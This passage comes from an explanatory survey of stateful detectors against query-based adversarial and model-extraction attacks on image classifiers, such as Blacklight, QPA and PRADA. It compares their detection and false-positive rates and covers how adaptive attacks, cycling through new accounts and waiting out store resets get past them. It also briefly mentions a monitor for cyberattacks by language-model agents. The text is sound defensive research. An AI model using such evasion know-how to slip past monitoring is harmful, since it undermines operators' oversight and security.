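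The remaining method, DuFFin, asks the target and a suspected copy the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, without adding anything to the answers. The three surrogates agreed with the target on 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of the questions, while four models not trained on its answers agreed on 27.8% to 70.5%. When a surrogate and one of the other models are picked at random, the surrogate has the higher score only 17% of the time, so the test does worse than guessing.

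The comparison is unusually hard, though, because three of those four models come from the same Qwen family as the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller version of the target, scored highest. Models from the same developer can easily look copied in a test based on shared answers, so a company that relied on the test could make a false accusation.

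## Monitoring the stream of queries

In *stateful detection*, the operator stores past queries and looks for suspicious relations among them, usually near-duplicates. Query limits and altered answers, by contrast, don't depend on what a user sends.

An attacker who probes the decision boundary can hardly avoid sending near-duplicates. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary normal from hundreds of slightly altered copies of one image, and a score-based search that stays within a distance ε of the original sends only images within 2ε of each other. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in tests on ImageNet, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary images.

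### The parts of a detector

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that most of these detectors share.

- A *feature extractor* turns each input into a short description that should change little when the input changes little.
- A *query store* holds the descriptions of past queries, either for one account or for all of them.
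- A *similarity test* compares each new query with the store and flags it if the match is closer than a threshold.
- An *action* follows a flag. The operator may reject the query or close the account.

Suppose a detector compares images directly and flags any query within an l2 distance of 0.06 of an earlier one. An attacker has an original image and a misclassified one 0.80 away, and repeatedly queries midpoints between them. An honest user sends eight photographs of the same parcel. The table shows the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one.

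| Query | Attacker's search | Honest burst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |

The detector flags the honest user at the second query and the attacker at the sixth. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 avoids flagging the honest user, but it delays detection of the attacker until the eighth query and misses any attack whose queries stay more than 0.02 apart.

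### One store per account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, store each account's queries separately. A neural network turns each CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, because l2 distance exaggerates such changes. The detector averages the distances from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's store. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order.

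Researchers measured the burden on an attacker by the number of accounts the operator would close before the attack succeeded. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and led to 288 account closures. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and led to 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible when each query needs 50 others for comparison.

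The detector therefore works like a 50-query limit only on accounts that send near-duplicates. An attacker with enough accounts can still get through, and both attacks eventually succeeded every time. At the $5 per account assumed earlier, the accounts for one Boundary Attack would cost $1,440. The researchers also tried altering each image before sending it, to disguise the query. The best disguise reduced the number of accounts to 97, but the attack then succeeded only 76% of the time.

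False positives are serious when they close a user's account. If every ordinary query had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a user who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing their account. The real risk should be lower, because the threshold was set using tens of thousands of stored images, and a smaller store contains fewer close neighbours.

### One store for everyone

Blacklight, a detector by Li, Shan and colleagues, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values into steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, slides a window of 20 values along a CIFAR-10 image, and computes a hash of each window. A hash is a code that changes completely if the contents change at all and can't feasibly be reversed. The image gives 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as a fingerprint. It rejects a query whose fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with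 an earlier fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so near-identical images usually have near-identical fingerprints. The operator mixes a secret value into the hashes so that attackers can't compute the fingerprints.

Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10. Their attacker opens a new account after every ban and continues for up to 100,000 queries.

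| Attack | Queries flagged, per-account store | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack succeeds, per-account store | Attack succeeds, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, which empties an account's store after each detection and so can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. Chen, Carlini and Wagner meant it to make attackers pay for accounts, but the test assumes that accounts are free. Under that assumption, Blacklight is clearly better, because opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

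Blacklight also stopped every attack on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. It detected HopSkipJump after six or seven queries on average. It needed 19 to 48 queries to detect the Boundary Attack, which approaches the original image slowly. With the threshold at 25 hashes, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

A global store of query fingerprints grows quickly, so Li, Shan and colleagues suggest emptying it about once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but in the team's simulation on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,092 resets to produce one adversarial example this way, or about three years of daily resets. Storage is a smaller problem, since the fingerprints of a million queries take about 2 gigabytes.

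Most of these results are for attackers who ignore the detector or disguise their queries in simple ways. Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, raised success rates against four such detectors from near 0% to near 100%. Li, Shan and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, had tested it against several countermeasures and concluded that it was robust, so a defence's success against its designers' own attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand others.

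### Detection against false positives

Hooda and colleagues prove two versions of the trade-off in the parcel example. The simpler one concerns a detector that rounds each of an input's *d* values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if the result exactly matches an earlier one. Ordinary images are scattered around widely separated points, and false positives occur when an image strays outside its own cell. The attacker adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation β to every value. If α is the false positive rate, then

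detection rate ≤ 1 − *q*(1 − α), with *q* = 1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)^*d*

*q* is the probability that the noise moves at least one value by more than half a unit, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The published formula instead uses the probability that the noise moves *every* value that far. The resulting limit is still valid, but for images it is so close to 100% that it is useless to the operator.

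With the corrected *q*, the limit falls sharply as the noise grows. For an input of 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 99.8% of queries when β = 0.10, 69% when β = 0.13, and 7% when β = 0.15. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% at β = 0.15 raises the limit only to 16%. Real detectors such as Blacklight are less brittle because they tolerate partial matches.

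The second theorem allows any feature extractor *H* that keeps distances roughly in proportion:

*K*_L‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*_U‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

If *M* is the average distance between two natural images, the detection rate is at most the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

(*K*_U/*K*_L) · *M*/(1 − α)

This length is never less than *M*, so the theorem limits detection only when the attacker's probes are longer than the typical distance between unrelated photographs. Real probes are far shorter, so the theorem allows a detection rate of almost 100%.

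The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 detector that hashes patterns of local texture, on up to a million images from each of two collections. With both extractors, a threshold that caught more attack queries also flagged more ordinary images, and larger probes were harder to detect. But larger probes gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, so evading detection this way makes the attack less efficient.

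In the second theorem, α is the chance that two particular natural images match, but a detector compares each new query with every image in the store. Suppose α is one in a million and matches are independent. A benign query then has about a 1% chance of matching something in a store of 10,000 images, and a 63% chance in a store of a million. A global store therefore needs a much stricter similarity test than a per-account one.

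### Looking at groups of queries

A detector can avoid part of this trade-off by using more than the closest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, QPA, that links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attack's queries form a large connected group, while most ordinary queries stay on their own. QPA adds up the similarities within each group and looks for unusually high totals. A neural network then examines the shape of suspicious groups with more than 15 queries.

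The table compares three detectors. Except for the video test, the figures are averages over six attacks and several image datasets. In the first four rows, attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. PIHA's averages exclude handwritten digits.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Flags that were correct | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| Ordinary images flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
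| Queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Frames of honest video flagged | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Success of adaptive attacks | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

The video test used frames from 100 YouTube clips of people's faces. Blacklight flagged almost a third of the frames, but fewer than one in 1,000 images in its developers' tests. Those tests used collections of mostly unrelated pictures, whereas many real services receive bursts of photos from phones or footage from security cameras. A false positive rate is therefore of little use for judging a detector without a description of the traffic.

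Blacklight also performed differently here, flagging only 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, compared with 94.9% in the original tests. The difference may be partly because only the original attacks had to produce a chosen class.

QPA's results need some caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained its neural network on sequences from the same kinds of attack they used to test it. The adaptive attacks in those tests were the kind Feng and colleagues had developed against detectors that look for a single close match, and an attack designed against QPA might do better. QPA also can't respond until it has linked more than 15 queries. One adaptive attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers attribute to images that took fewer than ten queries.

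### Looking for a trend over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) presents a detector that also uses the order of the queries. It collects similar queries, then examines how the model's score for the original class changes from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The researchers expect the scores for images from honest users to vary without a pattern. The operator can use this test even if users see only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

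They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test:

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) · Σ *rₖ*²/(*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of scores and *rₖ* measures how strongly each score is correlated with the one *k* queries earlier. If 15 scores fall by the same amount each time, *r*₁ = 0.8, and using only *k* = 1 gives *Q* = 11.7. Scores without a pattern would produce a value this large only about 0.06% of the time, far below the detector's cut-off of 2.5%. If the scores instead fluctuate with *r*₁ = 0.1, *Q* is only 0.18, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about two thirds of the time.

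Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 300 benign ones, each 50 queries long, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benign sequences were random photographs, noisy copies of one image, and successive camera stills. Their detector flagged every attack and no benign sequence. With its recommended settings, Blacklight also caught every attack but flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences on both datasets. When they tuned it to avoid these false positives, it caught only 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

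In a separate test on a mixed stream, they report a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for an ordinary service, because 2,000 of the 7,000 honest images were camera stills. The paper's definition of a false positive rate also doesn't match its results table.

No adaptive attack succeeded against the similarity stage within 50,000 queries, but the attacks were probably weak. In the same experiment, none succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98% there for the same two attacks. Legitimate footage can also have a trend, for example when a camera zooms in or daylight fades, so a wider range of video would test the idea better.

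### Detecting someone who trains a surrogate

An attacker who trains a surrogate might send no near-duplicates, but Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based augmentation produces them because it makes each new image from an old one. With 784 pixels and a step of 0.1 per pixel, the new image is at most 2.8 from the old one in l2 distance, and many will be close to that maximum. The distances between an honest user's images should vary more smoothly.

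Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe PRADA, a 2019 detector by Juuti and colleagues, as collecting the l2 distances between a user's queries and raising an alarm if they don't follow a bell curve. They point out that altering the images can change these distances greatly, and that an attacker can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Honest users can also trigger the alarm. If a clinic sends both X-rays and photographs of skin, the distances may form two humps instead of one.

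SEAT, a 2021 detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses a trained similarity encoder instead of raw l2 distance. Hooda and colleagues report that it can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. They attribute this to the same near-duplicate queries, so it may not extend to attackers who query with natural images. The CIFAR-10 surrogates described earlier trained on up to 45,000 different photographs, which need not contain any suspicious pairs. A monitor could still flag the number of queries or an unusual choice of subjects, but a picture agency labeling its archive would send similar traffic.

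### Can every copying attempt look ordinary?

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer asks whether any monitor could guarantee protection. An *observational defence* tries to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it stops clients who are trying to copy the model. Karchmer proves that for some models no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound.

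The proof uses *covert learning*, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. In covert learning, a client learns about a function by querying it, but an observer who sees every query and answer can't work out what the client has learned. The client disguises the useful queries so that they look random to anyone with realistic computing power.

The theorem assumes that a decision tree of moderate size can represent the model, that the defence runs in a reasonable time, and that *learning parity with noise* is very hard. In this problem, a solver has to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings and is told whether each has an odd number of ones in those positions, but some of the answers are wrong. No efficient method is known for solving this problem.

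The result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every copying attempt can go unnoticed. The known disguises imitate random strings of bits, which a service that expects photographs could reject. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but gives no practical number of queries. A strict query limit might therefore still make a particular attack impractical.

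### Attacks that need almost no queries

When an attacker builds the surrogate from public data, the target receives only the finished adversarial examples. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that monitoring queries cannot detect such attacks, and Li, Shan and colleagues say the same of Blacklight. The attacker can use a different photograph for each attempt, so the queries have nothing in common. Monitoring gives a useful signal only if the attacker also submits the original photograph or several altered versions of it.

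Both groups suggest combining their detectors with *ensemble adversarial training*, which trains the target model on adversarial examples made with several other models. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a single-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it also nearly doubled the model's error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### When attacks are rare

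Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day and its detector flags 96% of attack queries, which is QPA's average. The table shows the share of flags that are correct at QPA's two false positive rates, 0.04% for ordinary images and 0.23% for video frames.

| Attack queries per day | Share of traffic | Correct flags, ordinary images | Correct flags, video frames |
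|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 96% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 19% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 2% | 0.4% |

QPA's developers tested it with attacks at 1% of traffic, as in the top row. Some of the attacks described earlier can still work with a hundred queries a day, but at that rate the detector would flag about 4,000 ordinary images to catch 96 attack queries. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor for cyberattacks by language-model agents, which did much better with 10 times as much background traffic than with 100 times.

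The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Rejecting 4,000 of 10 million queries would inconvenience few people, but closing 4,000 accounts a day would be a disaster. An operator could wait for several flags before closing an account, but false alarms are not independent, because similar images tend to come from the same user. If they were independent, someone who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have only about a 0.006% chance of getting five or more at QPA's lower rate. In practice, a customer with a fixed camera could reach five within minutes.

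The problem is worse for surrogate training, because a single query is weak evidence of copying and the operator has to judge the whole account. Suppose 10,000 customers each send at least 45,000 images a month and one of them is copying the model. If a test detects 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, it will flag about 100 honest customers a month, and each flagged account will have less than a 1% chance of belonging to the copier.
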